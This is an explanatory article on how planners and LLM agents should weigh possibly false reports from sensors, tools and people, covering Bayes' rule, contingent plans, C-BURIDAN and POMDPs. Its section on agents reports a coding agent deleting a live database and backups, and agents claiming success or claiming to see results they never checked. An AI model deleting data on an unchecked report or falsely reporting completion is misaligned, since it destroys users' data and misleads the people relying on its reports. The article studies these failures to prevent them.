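# Planning on Observations That May Be False: AI Agents, Tool Outputs and Human Inputs

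## Acting on reports that may be false

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents steer robots. Others run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it, and they book travel, edit code or administer servers. Hardly any agent has direct access to the facts its plan depends on. A warehouse robot works from a camera image of a shelf, which may be blurred, and a program that manages a database works from a line of text from a backup tool, which may be wrong. Researchers in operations research and artificial intelligence have studied planning under these conditions since the 1960s, mostly with noisy physical sensors in mind. LLM agents have widened the problem because they get information from software, web pages, other agents and people, and because many of them have permission to delete data,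 make payments and send messages.

### States, observations and beliefs

The *state* is the set of facts about the world that matter to the plan, whether or not the agent knows them. An *observation* is any report the agent receives, and a *source* is whatever produces it: a sensor, a tool, another agent or a person. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, also treats both user input and tool output as observations. This broad definition is useful because a user's statement about a server can be false, just as a thermometer's reading can.

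An agent that cannot see the state can still hold a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything it has observed. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018) gave a logical account of such beliefs that assumes an agent's actions and sensors are both prone to error. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) extends their account and uses the example of a robot facing a wall. A reading of 5 units does not guarantee that the wall is 5 units away, but it should raise the robot's degree of belief that it is. Moving with imprecise motors can make the belief less certain, and sensing can make it more certain even when the sensor is noisy.

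How far a report should shift the belief depends on the *observation model*, the probability of each possible report in each state. If the source reports only whether a condition holds, two numbers fully describe the model. The *miss rate* is how often the source fails to report the condition when it holds, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it reports the condition when it does not hold.

Both terms come from alarms, but the condition being reported need not be bad. If a tool reports when backups finish, a false alarm is a report that a backup finished when it did not. Anyone quoting a rate therefore has to specify the condition first. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), software runs checks on every tool result. The condition is a faulty result, so a false alarm is a check that fails on a result with no fault.

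Neither rate is the probability that a particular report is true. That probability also depends on how likely the condition was beforehand, and Bayes' rule combines the two. In words: the belief in a state after a report is proportional to the belief before it, multiplied by the probability of getting that report in that state. In symbols, for a state s and an observation o,

P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o).

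P(s) is the *prior*, the belief before the report, and P(s | o) is the *posterior*, the belief after it. The denominator P(o) is the overall probability of the report, which is the sum of P(o | s) × P(s) over every possible state. With only two states, you can instead update on a positive report by multiplying the odds that the condition holds by (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate.

### A backup that may not exist

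Suppose an agent is freeing disk space, and its plan allows it to delete a database once a tool returns "backup complete". The figures in this example are invented. Before the agent calls the tool, there is a 90% chance that the backup is complete. The tool always returns "backup complete" when the backup is complete, but it also does so 20% of the time when the backup is incomplete.

Over 1,000 such occasions, the backup would be complete on 900, and the tool would return "complete" on all of them. It would also return "complete" on 20 of the 100 occasions when the backup was incomplete. Of these 920 messages, 900 are true, so the belief that the backup is complete after one message is 900/920, or about 0.978. The shortcut gives the same result, with the odds rising from 9 to 1 to 45 to 1.

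Suppose a correct deletion gains 10, a deletion with no backup loses 1,000, and leaving the database alone is worth 0. The expected value of deleting is then 0.978 × 10 − 0.022 × 1,000, or about −12, so the agent should leave the database alone even though it is 98% sure that the backup exists. For a gain G and a loss L, deleting has a positive expected value only when the agent's probability that the backup exists exceeds L / (G + L), which here is 1,000/1,010, or slightly above 99%.

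The same calculation with other error rates and a smaller loss gives quite different advice:

| What the agent has to go on | Belief that the backup is complete | Value of deleting if an error costs 1,000 | Value of deleting if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message yet | 0.900 | −91 | −1 |
| "Complete", false-alarm rate 20% | 0.978 | −12 | +7.6 |
| "Complete", false-alarm rate 9% | 0.990 | 0 | +8.9 |
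| "Complete", false-alarm rate 5% | 0.994 | +4.4 | +9.4 |
| "Complete", false-alarm rate 0% | 1.000 | +10 | +10 |

If the loss from an error is 100, a message from the tool with the 20% false-alarm rate is enough to justify the deletion, because it raises the expected value of deleting from slightly negative to positive. If the loss is 1,000, the tool's false-alarm rate would have to be below 9% for its message to justify the deletion.

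### Reliable and decisive

A plan of the form "if the tool returns X, do Y" usually rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the report is *reliable*, meaning never false, and the second is that it is *decisive*, meaning that it settles by itself which branch the agent should follow. In the table, "complete" is unreliable but still decisive at a cost of 100. At a cost of 1,000 it is neither, because the agent should keep the database whichever message the tool returns, and so calling the tool cannot affect the choice. Whether a report is decisive therefore depends on the stakes and the prior as well as the source's accuracy, and any nonzero error rate is too high for some decisions.

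A tool's reports can differ in reliability. The backup tool always reports "complete" when a backup is complete, so the message "not complete" is never false and needs no further check, whatever the stakes. A single accuracy score for the tool would hide the difference between this message and "complete", which can be false.

A report can also be true without showing that an action is safe. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the hosting provider's interface let one call delete a volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production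 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. A report that backups existed would have been true until the deletion, but a plan that relied on it would not have checked whether any copy would survive.

### How reports go wrong

A false-alarm rate measures how often an error occurs but not what causes it. The cause matters to a planner because it determines whether asking again will help. A well-documented 2017 accident at the code-hosting company GitLab, which involved no AI agent, illustrates most of the possible causes.

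GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer removed about 300 GB of data from the company's primary database server while believing that the command was running on the secondary one. When the team looked for the daily backups, they found an empty storage bucket. The backup job had failed each time because it used version 9.2 of a program on a database that required version 9.6. The system sent emails about these errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The engineers saw no alerts and assumed that the backups were working, although the alarm had a 100% miss rate for this failure.

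*Random noise*, which the robot at the wall illustrates, is the simplest kind of error. The readings scatter around the true distance and their errors are independent, so averaging several readings gives a more accurate estimate.

*Bias* shifts every reading in the same direction. If someone mounts the robot's range sensor one unit too far forward, every reading comes out one unit short, and a hundred readings will be consistent but wrong. GitLab's backup job had a similar fault. It chose its program version by looking for a data directory that did not exist on the servers where it ran, so it fell back to the old version and would have done so again the next night. An error that recurs whenever the agent queries the same source is a *persistent error*, and repeating the query does not expose it.

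*Staleness* affects reports that were true when the source made them. GitLab restored its service from a snapshot about six hours old. The snapshot was an accurate copy of the database at 17:20, but it lacked what users had added afterwards, which the company estimated at about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 accounts. Stale facts are easy to mistake for current ones because they were once true. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, where they tested LLM agents with false search results. For a question about the German chancellor, they inserted the name of a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz.

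A *false success message* reports an action as done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the actual state of its software environment, and gives the example of an agent that says it has submitted a return request when no return exists. The customer, or a second agent that delegated the task, receives that claim as an observation. Ordinary software produces similar messages. In the tool failures that Sethi (2026) compiled in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, some results have the status "ok" but contain a value that is empty, truncated, corrupted or out of date.

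A *misunderstanding* can arise even when the source is faultless. Before the deletion, GitLab's engineers had been running a replication program that printed nothing. The program normally prints nothing until the primary server starts sending data, but the company's instructions did not mention this, and the engineers thought it was malfunctioning. One of them suspected that leftover files were the cause and set out to wipe the directory. LLM agents can misread a situation on even less evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent booking a trip clicked through a web page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the result. The agent said it could see the reservation details, then created two real calendar events with the status "confirmed".

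A deliberately false report also contributed to the GitLab accident. A troll had reported an employee for abuse, staff overlooked whose account it was, and the job deleting the account added some of the load that first disrupted the database. Someone who files a report to get a particular result can tailor it to what the recipient tends to believe, so an error rate measured on honest reports no longer applies.

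### Tool calls and the agent loop

LLM agents are exposed to every one of these errors because of how they obtain information. A language model only produces text, so to act on anything it needs a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool, such as a web search or a database query, and supplies the arguments. In the process set out in Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the developer describes each tool in a schema, which lists its name and inputs. The model emits a request that fits the schema. The developer's program, or in some cases Anthropic's server, runs the operation and puts the result into the conversation. The model receives only the schema and the result, not the code behind the tool.

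The *agent loop* repeats this exchange. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains it for Codex, OpenAI's family of programming agents:

1. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call.
3. If it returns a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
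4. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user and requests no further tool.

An early false output therefore stays in the prompt for every later decision in the task. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that represents the history, and the model then works from this condensed version of its earlier observations.

The format of tool results does little to separate good reports from bad. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to external software, provides a flag that marks a result as an error. The tool's own server sets the flag, so a failure that the server does not detect looks like a success. Developers can also declare the form a result should take, and the receiving program can check the result against it. This check will catch a temperature that arrives as a word, but not a reading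 of 22.5 degrees when the true temperature is 12. The standard allows an optional last-modified date on some content, which helps with staleness, but the result format has no field for an error rate.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that in data analysis, a wrong result can reach the agent without an exception or a malformed response. In tests reported in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents caught explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. Yang and colleagues trace several ways such values reach the agent. A search tool may compose its answer from unreliable sources, a sub-agent (a second model to which the first delegates work) writes its report in its own words, and a code executor runs programs that a model wrote. The user's messages go into the same prompt, including anything the user has misremembered or left ambiguous.

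No step of the agent loop computes a posterior probability. When a backup tool reports "complete", the word enters the prompt without the prior probability of 0.9 or the tool's 20% error rate, so any weighing of the report has to happen inside the model. Developers have had little evidence on how well models do this because, as Yang and colleagues observe, the established benchmarks for tool use largely assume that tool outputs are correct.

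## Plans that branch on a sensor's report

A *contingent plan* has later steps that depend on what the agent observes while carrying it out. In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins give the example of a driver who plans to take Western Avenue, or Ashland if Western is blocked. Most early planning programs could not produce such a plan. They were designed on the assumption that the planner knew all the initial conditions, could predict the outcome of every action, and was the only source of change in the world, so a plan had no reason to branch. Warplan-C was an exception in 1976, but researchers mostly dropped the subject until the early 1990s, when they built planners that could start from incomplete information and gather more along the way. Most of these planners still relied on the gathered information being true.

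### States, sensing and the plan tree

Blumenthal and Shani (2023), in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, give the usual definition of a contingent planning problem. It has five parts, written ⟨P, A_act, A_sense, φ_I, G⟩:

- P is a set of facts, such as "the agent is in square (1,3)". A state makes each fact true or false.
- A_act is the set of acting actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which are the changes it makes.
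- A_sense is the set of sensing actions. Each has preconditions and a list of facts whose values it reveals.
- φ_I is a formula describing the states the world could be in at the start.
- G is the goal, a condition that the final state must meet.

The definition is still current. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) starts from the same five parts to plan maintenance work on the Moon.

In this kind of planning, a belief is the set of states the agent considers possible, without probabilities. Brafman and Shani (2012) illustrate this in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* with a game on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left square, (1,1), and has to reach the top-right square, (4,4). One monster, called a Wumpus, is in either (2,3) or (3,2), and another is in either (3,4) or (4,3), so the initial belief contains four states. The agent cannot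 see a Wumpus but can smell one from a neighbouring square. Smelling at (2,2) is useless because that square borders both possible locations of the first Wumpus and always has a stench. At (1,3) there is a stench only if the first Wumpus is in (2,3).

The agent updates its belief in two steps. When it acts, it replaces each state in the set with the state that the action would lead to. When it senses, it deletes every state in which the sensor would have given a different report. Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, write the second step as

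new belief = { s in b : o(a, s) = o },

where b is the set after action a, o is the report received, and o(a, s) is the report that the sensor would give in state s. A stench at (1,3) deletes the two states in which (2,3) is empty. In both remaining states (3,2) is free, so the agent can safely go that way.

The plan itself is a tree. Each node is an action, and a sensing action has one branch for each report it could return. The agent starts at the root and follows the branch that matches each report. A tree solves the problem if it reaches the goal from every state in the initial belief. If actions have costs, the planner can look for the tree with the cheapest worst case. Bonet and Geffner define the cost V of reaching the goal from a belief b as

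V(b) = min over actions a of [ cost of a + max over reports o of V(b after a and o) ].

The planner picks an action and then receives the worst possible report, meaning the least convenient true one, because the formula doesn't include false reports.

### Replanning instead of building the whole tree

A full tree quickly becomes too large. Twenty yes-or-no observations in a row can produce over a million branches. Brafman and Shani avoid this with a program called SDR (Sample, Determinize, Replan), which plans for one possibility at a time:

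1. It picks one state from the belief and supposes that this is the true one.
2. It finds a sequence of actions that would work if every sensing action returned the report that fits this state.
3. It carries out the sequence and deletes states from the belief as reports come in.
4. If a report contradicts the supposition, it picks another state from those that remain and plans again.

The supposition is usually wrong, but each contradiction rules out at least one state. An earlier program, CLG, used a more optimistic assumption. If an action required a fact to be true, CLG planned to check the fact first and assumed the check would show that it was true.

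Replanning saves computation, but the agent doesn't prepare in advance for what might go wrong. Pryor and Collins give the example of someone who trusts a forecast of sunshine and leaves the umbrella at home. When it starts to rain, no new plan can use the umbrella. They also point out that a sensing action can change the world, so an agent that senses before it has a complete plan might make its goal unreachable.

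Recent work still has to make this trade-off. *POrTAL* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding quickly made plans to a search tree and replanning where observations depart from them. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) computes complete trees for robots, but the computation required rises rapidly with the number of hypotheses about the world. In *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026), a robot reduces its uncertainty about its position by touching things, and the planner treats its contact sensing as exact to limit the number of branches. The assumption of perfect sensing therefore persists partly because allowing for false reports would add branches to trees that are already too big.

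### What one false report does to the belief

Brafman and Shani explicitly assume that observations are "deterministic and accurate". Each report also describes the world at the moment of sensing, and only the agent's own actions can change the world afterwards. Under these conditions, the true state always remains in the agent's belief because the sensor's report always matches it.

Now suppose that the first Wumpus is in (2,3) and that the agent, standing in (1,3), wrongly detects no stench. The agent deletes both states in which (2,3) is occupied, including the true one. Because (2,3) is free in both remaining states, the agent is now certain that the square is free, and its plan may lead it into the Wumpus.

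Suppose the agent is more careful and walks round to (3,1), where there is a stench only if the Wumpus is in (3,2). It correctly detects no stench. This report deletes the two remaining states and leaves the belief empty. The second report could not restore the true state, which the first had deleted, because the update rule only deletes states.

An empty belief is a sign that something has gone wrong, but a program has to check for it. In the idealised version of SDR, the main loop runs until the goal holds in every state in the belief. Any statement is true of every member of an empty set, so a literal implementation would stop when the belief was empty and treat the goal as reached. Brafman and Shani had no reason to guard against this, since accurate observations never empty the set. Bonet and Geffner (2013), in *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing*, count a sequence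 of actions and reports as possible only if the belief is non-empty. A contradiction can also go unnoticed at first. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* gives an example where the planner's description of the world becomes inconsistent after a sensing action, but the inconsistency only becomes apparent at the next step.

Often there is no contradiction. If the agent stays in (1,3) and its nose fails the same way each time, every further report agrees with the false belief. A stale report does the same harm as a false one. The agent deletes a state because it was impossible when the sensor took its reading, and the world then changes into that state. Pryor and Collins's planner, Cassandra, cannot represent such a change because it leaves out all events the agent does not cause.

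According to the survey *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), the widely used robot planning framework ROSPlan handles noisy sensing poorly, and conflicting observations can make a robot keep repeating the same behaviour.

One possible repair is to let a sensor give more than one report in the same state, which Bonet and Geffner's 2013 model allows. If an inspector sometimes misses a defect, "no defect" becomes a possible report whether or not there is one, so the agent no longer rules out the true state when it receives that report. But if the inspector can also raise false alarms, both reports are possible in both states, and neither rules anything out. Inspection is then useless to the planner, even if the inspector errs once in a million times, because the planner tracks only which states are possible, not how likely they are.

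Blumenthal and Shani, whose definition also excludes noisy observations, suggest a different solution. Suppose a robot has an unreliable wall detector. The designer adds an artificial fact, a green light that comes on when the detector fires, instead of modelling a noisy observation of the wall. The robot observes the light perfectly, but the light is only loosely related to the wall. This describes tool outputs well, because a language-model agent can be sure that it received the words "backup complete" without being sure that the backup is complete. The method leaves the planner's definition of sensing unchanged, but it still needs a probability that the light is on when there is no wall.

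### C-BURIDAN and the blemished widget

In 1994, Draper, Hanks and Weld presented C-BURIDAN, an early planner that used such probabilities, in *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution*. It extended BURIDAN, which could handle actions with uncertain results but could not branch, and CNLP, published by Peot and Smith in 1992, which could branch but could not represent a noisy sensor because it labelled facts only as true, false or unknown. Given a goal, a list of actions, a probability for each possible initial state and a threshold, C-BURIDAN searches for a plan whose chance of success is at least the threshold.

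In the paper's example, a robot has to paint a widget, process it and notify its supervisor. Processing means shipping the widget if it is sound and rejecting it if it is flawed. The widget has a 0.3 chance of being flawed. The robot cannot detect flaws directly, but it can inspect for blemishes. At the start, all flawed widgets are blemished and no sound ones are. The inspection reports "bad" for 90% of blemished widgets and "ok" for the rest, so its miss rate is 10%. It always reports "ok" for unblemished widgets, so its false-alarm rate is zero.

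If we ignore painting failures, a robot that ships every widget succeeds with probability 0.7. If it inspects first, ships on "ok" and rejects on "bad", it fails only when the widget is flawed and the inspection misses the blemish. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.97. A "bad" report is more reliable than an "ok" report. A companion paper, *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (posted online in 2013), calculates that a widget is certain to be blemished after "bad" and still has a 0.041 chance of being blemished after "ok".

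In the full example, painting works only 95% of the time, so shipping everything succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the plan with an inspection succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215.

Painting also causes a subtler problem, because it removes the blemish and leaves the flaw. If the robot inspects a freshly painted widget, the report is always "ok", and the robot ships everything, just as if it had no sensor. The success rate falls back to 0.665 even though the sensor is working exactly as specified. Its report about the blemish is true, but the blemish no longer has any connection with the flaw. C-BURIDAN finds the right order as follows, with the threshold set at 0.8:

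1. It builds a plan to paint, ship and notify, and calculates a success probability of 0.665, which is too low.
2. To cover flawed widgets, it adds the action of rejecting. Shipping and rejecting now conflict, because either one makes the widget "processed" and so prevents the other from working. No ordering of the two removes the conflict.
3. It adds an inspection before both actions and attaches a *context* to each, meaning the reports under which the robot should carry it out. Shipping gets the context "ok" and rejecting gets "bad".
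4. The inspection depends on the original blemish, which painting could remove, so the planner puts the inspection before the painting.
5. It calculates a success probability of 0.9215 and returns the plan.

The robot notifies its supervisor after either report, so the two branches join again at the end. CNLP could not rejoin branches once they had split, so any steps they shared had to be repeated in each.

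Draper and colleagues also assume that repeated readings err independently, and they note that inspecting more than once would give a better plan. With two inspections, and rejection if either reports "bad", a flawed widget gets through 1% of the time, and the success probability before painting rises from 0.97 to 0.997. If the inspection missed the same blemish every time, a second inspection would leave that probability at 0.97, but a planner that assumed independence would still predict 0.997.

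### How many false alarms the branch can stand

The original example has no false alarms. Adding them shows when a plan should stop branching on the sensor. Let f be the probability that the inspection reports "bad" for an unblemished widget, and leave painting failures aside, since they reduce every plan's success by the same factor. A robot that obeys the sensor succeeds with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (1 − f) = 0.97 − 0.7f.

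The first term covers flawed widgets that it rejects, and the second covers sound ones that it ships. Shipping everything succeeds with probability 0.7, so obeying the sensor is better only if 0.3 × 0.9 exceeds 0.7f, which requires f to be below about 0.386.

| False-alarm rate f | Success if the robot obeys the sensor | Success if it ships everything | Chance that a widget reported "bad" is flawed |
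|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.386 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The last column shows why the break-even point falls where it does. Above that point, a widget that the sensor reports as "bad" is more likely to be sound than flawed, so rejecting it is a mistake. The sensor still carries information at f = 0.5, where a "bad" report raises the chance of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.44, but that rise is too small to change what the robot should do.

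The break-even false-alarm rate depends on how common flaws are. If p is the prior probability of a flaw, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the robot should obey the sensor rather than ship everything only if p(1 − m) exceeds (1 − p)f. If 5% of widgets were flawed instead of 30%, f would have to be below about 0.047. An inspection with a 10% false-alarm rate would therefore improve the results when 30% of widgets are flawed but worsen them when 5% are.

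In these figures, shipping a flawed widget is as bad as rejecting a sound one. The same is true in C-BURIDAN, because it evaluates a plan only by whether it reaches the goal. If shipping a flawed widget were twice as bad, the limit on f in the original factory would double to about 0.77.

Pryor and Collins object that C-BURIDAN needs probabilities before it can plan, and that wrong ones undermine the plan. Cassandra needs no probabilities and constructs plans that are guaranteed to work, provided that its designers have listed every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome. The objection is fair, but a plan still depends on error rates even if the planner leaves them out. A planner that takes every report as true behaves as if the false-alarm rate were zero, so it would reject widgets reported as "bad" even at f = 0.5.

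Cassandra's approach is more useful against false reports because it records which facts each branch depends on. In the driving example, the route along Ashland works whether or not Western is blocked, so a false report of a blockage causes at most a detour, while a false report that Western is clear leaves the driver stuck. An extended version of the program can also find plans that need no report. In a standard puzzle, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking the bomb in a toilet disarms it. If the agent cannot find out which package holds the bomb, it can dunk both. This works only when the actions for one case do no harm in the other. It would not work for the widget, because the robot cannot both ship and reject it.

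### Loops that stop when the sensor reports success

Many plans repeat an action until a report indicates that it has worked. In *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, Levesque (1996) treated plans as small programs and analysed them in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their effects. He counted a program as a correct plan if the robot knows from the outset that running it will lead to the goal. He assumed exact sensors and left noisy ones as an open problem. Belle (2018) addressed that problem in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, using Bacchus and colleagues' account of noisy sensing.

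Belle's main example is a robot felling a tree that is between 1 and 10 units thick. Each chop removes one unit. The robot chops, checks whether the tree is still up, and repeats until the sensor reports "down". With exact sensing and reliable chops, the tree is down when the loop ends, whatever its thickness. The loop also works if each chop has a 10% chance of doing nothing. The number of chops needed is then unpredictable, but after a failed chop the sensor reports that the tree is still up, and the robot chops again.

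An unreliable sensor is much worse for this loop. Suppose it always reports "down" when the tree is down, but also does so 5% of the time when the tree is standing, with independent errors. The thickest trees, at 10 units, are still standing at the first nine checks, and a single false "down" ends the loop. The chance that the robot walks away from one of these trees before it falls is therefore 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

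The opposite error keeps the loop going too long. An extra swing at a fallen tree may be harmless, but an agent that retries a payment until a tool reports success could pay twice if the first report of failure was false.

A better rule is to stop when the probability that the tree has fallen is high enough. Suppose that each thickness from 1 to 10 is equally likely at the start and that chops are reliable. If the sensor first reports "down" after the first chop, the probability that the tree has fallen is only 0.69. If the first "down" comes after the fifth chop, the probability is 0.80, and after the ninth it is 0.95. The same report is more credible when it comes later because the tree was already more likely to have fallen before the sensor reported. A robot with a 90% threshold would check again in the first two cases and stop in the third.

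Belle builds this into a new standard of correctness. A plan is *epistemically correct* if it can end with the robot holding the required degree of belief in the goal. In one of his examples, the goal is to be more than 80% sure that at most 5 units of the tree remain. A first reading of 5.5 lowers the robot's confidence, so it chops again, and it stops after readings of 4.5 and 3.9. The plan has then met this standard, although the tree may still be thicker than 5 units. Without noise, the new standard guarantees everything Levesque's did.

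With noise, a plan can be epistemically correct and still never end. Belle proves this with a robot that must pick up a saw before cutting a tree of thickness 1. Picking up the saw sometimes fails, and the robot gets no report either way. If it has the saw, it cuts the tree, receives "down" and stops. Otherwise, it receives "up" and enters a part of the program that never finishes. The plan is still epistemically correct because the definition requires only that some run ends in the right belief, and the successful run does. To be sure that "repeat until done" will stop, someone has to prove separately that every run the noise makes possible ends. Even then, there is only some probability that the tree is down when the plan stops.

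## Planning with probabilities over states

If a robot chops until it is 90% sure the tree has fallen, someone has to choose the 90% threshold. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the designer instead assigns a value to each outcome, and the planner calculates how sure the agent must be before it acts. The model came from operations research, where its mathematics dates from the 1960s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explained it for researchers in artificial intelligence.

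### The model and the belief update

A POMDP has six parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩. The agent that wants to free disk space by deleting a database can serve as an example:

- S is the set of states. Here the backup is either complete or incomplete.
- A is the set of actions: delete the database, leave it alone, or query the backup tool.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Querying the tool leaves the state as it was.
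- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Deleting earns 10 if the backup is complete and −1,000 if it isn't.
- Ω is the set of observations, "complete" and "not complete".
- O(s′, a, o) is the observation model, the probability of report o when action a has led to state s′. If the agent queries the tool and the backup is incomplete, "complete" has probability 0.2.

Any action can both change the world and produce a report, so there is no separate list of sensing actions. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives forward and learns from the crash that it was in a dead end. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step it is delayed.

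After each action and report, the agent updates its belief b in two steps. It first predicts where the action has left the world:

predicted(s′) = Σ over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s).

It then corrects the prediction by the likelihood of the report:

new b(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × predicted(s′) / P(o | b, a).

The second step is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

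Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal. The agent can detect only whether it is at the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and an agent that would hit a wall stays put. At first the agent is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. When it moves east, the prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The agent does not detect the goal, so the correction sets the probability of square 3 to 0 and rescales the rest, giving 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After the agent moves east again and still does not detect the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

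The goal detector in this example is never wrong, so a single report can still rule out a state permanently. If the detector instead missed the goal 20% of the time, the first report would leave square 3 with a probability of 0.091, and later reports could raise it again. The planners that track only sets of possible states could not restore a state after a false report had removed it.

The prediction step also accounts for stale reports, provided that T describes how the world changes. If a condition is 85% likely to hold now, and has a 10% chance of changing before the agent acts whether or not it holds now, the agent should act on a 78% probability that it holds.

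The agent needs to remember only its belief, which is a *sufficient statistic* for the history. The past affects the next state and the next report only through the current state, and the belief already includes everything the old reports revealed about that state. Two agents with the same belief should therefore act alike, even if their histories differ. A language-model agent's prompt is a history, and condensing it, as Codex does when the prompt grows too long, is not guaranteed to keep everything the agent needs.

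### Choosing actions by their effect on the belief

A *policy* for a POMDP gives an action for every belief. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, define the value of a belief, under the best possible policy, by a *Bellman equation*, which expresses it in terms of the values of the beliefs that could come next:

V(b) = max over actions a of [ Σ over s of b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σ over o of P(o | b, a) × V(b after a and o) ].

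The first sum is the reward the agent expects now. The second is the average value of the beliefs it might hold after the next report, weighted by how likely each report is. Bonet and Geffner's equation for contingent plans has the same form, but uses the worst report instead of the average. A planner that tracked only possibilities could not use a sensor that errs once in a million times. With probabilities, the planner gives that error a weight of about one in a million and can compare that weight with the harm the error would do.

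### The tiger problem

The best-known example of a POMDP has two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the treasure door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger placed at random.

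With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. One report raises the belief to 0.85, and opening the other door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second report on the same side raises the belief to about 0.97 and the value to +6.7. Each report multiplies the odds for the side it indicates by 0.85/0.15, so a second report that contradicts the first returns the belief to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on how many more reports have placed the tiger on one side than on the other.

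| Lead | Belief if listening is 85% accurate | Value of opening the other door | Belief if listening is 65% accurate | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.65 | −28.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | 0.775 | −14.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | 0.865 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 0.999 | +9.9 | 0.922 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | +10.0 | 0.957 | +5.2 |

The optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed is to listen until one side has a lead of two reports and then open the other door. They draw it as a *plan graph* with three nodes for listening (at a lead of zero, or of one on either side) and two for opening a door. Each report moves the agent along an arrow to the next node. An agent that follows the graph does no probability calculations because the planner did them in advance.

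The agent stops at a lead of two, even though a lead of three would make the door worth 9.4, because the game restarts after every door and more listening delays the next treasure. Counting each listen and each door as one step, the agent earns about 1.08 per step by stopping at two and about 0.98 by waiting for three. In a single game with no time pressure, it should wait for three, which would earn about 5.2 on average after subtracting the listening penalties, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two.

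When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the optimal policy needed a lead of five and a larger graph, which has eleven nodes by the same construction. I estimate from the odds in the table that the average number of reports before the agent opens a door rises from under 3 to about 15. The agent then loses more reward by listening than it gains by opening the right door, but it has no way to wait without a penalty, and listening forever would lose still more. As Cassandra and colleagues made the tiger less dangerous, the best policy was to listen only once, and eventually not at all.

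The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, the agent should open a door if its belief exceeds 0.90 and otherwise listen, since listening loses only 1. With two steps left, the best policy never opens a door first, however confident the agent is, because opening one resets the game and the agent would take its last step with no information about the two new doors.

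### Why information has value

An agent can fix a plan in advance, such as "listen, then open the right-hand door if the report is 'left', and otherwise listen again". The plan's expected value is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, so plotting it against the belief gives a straight line. Because the agent can choose the best plan for its current belief, the optimal value is the upper edge of a collection of these lines. Such an edge is always *convex*, meaning that it never bends downwards. With more than two states, the lines become planes, and the upper surface is shaped like a bowl. The agent does best near the rim, where it is almost certain of the state, and worst near the middle.

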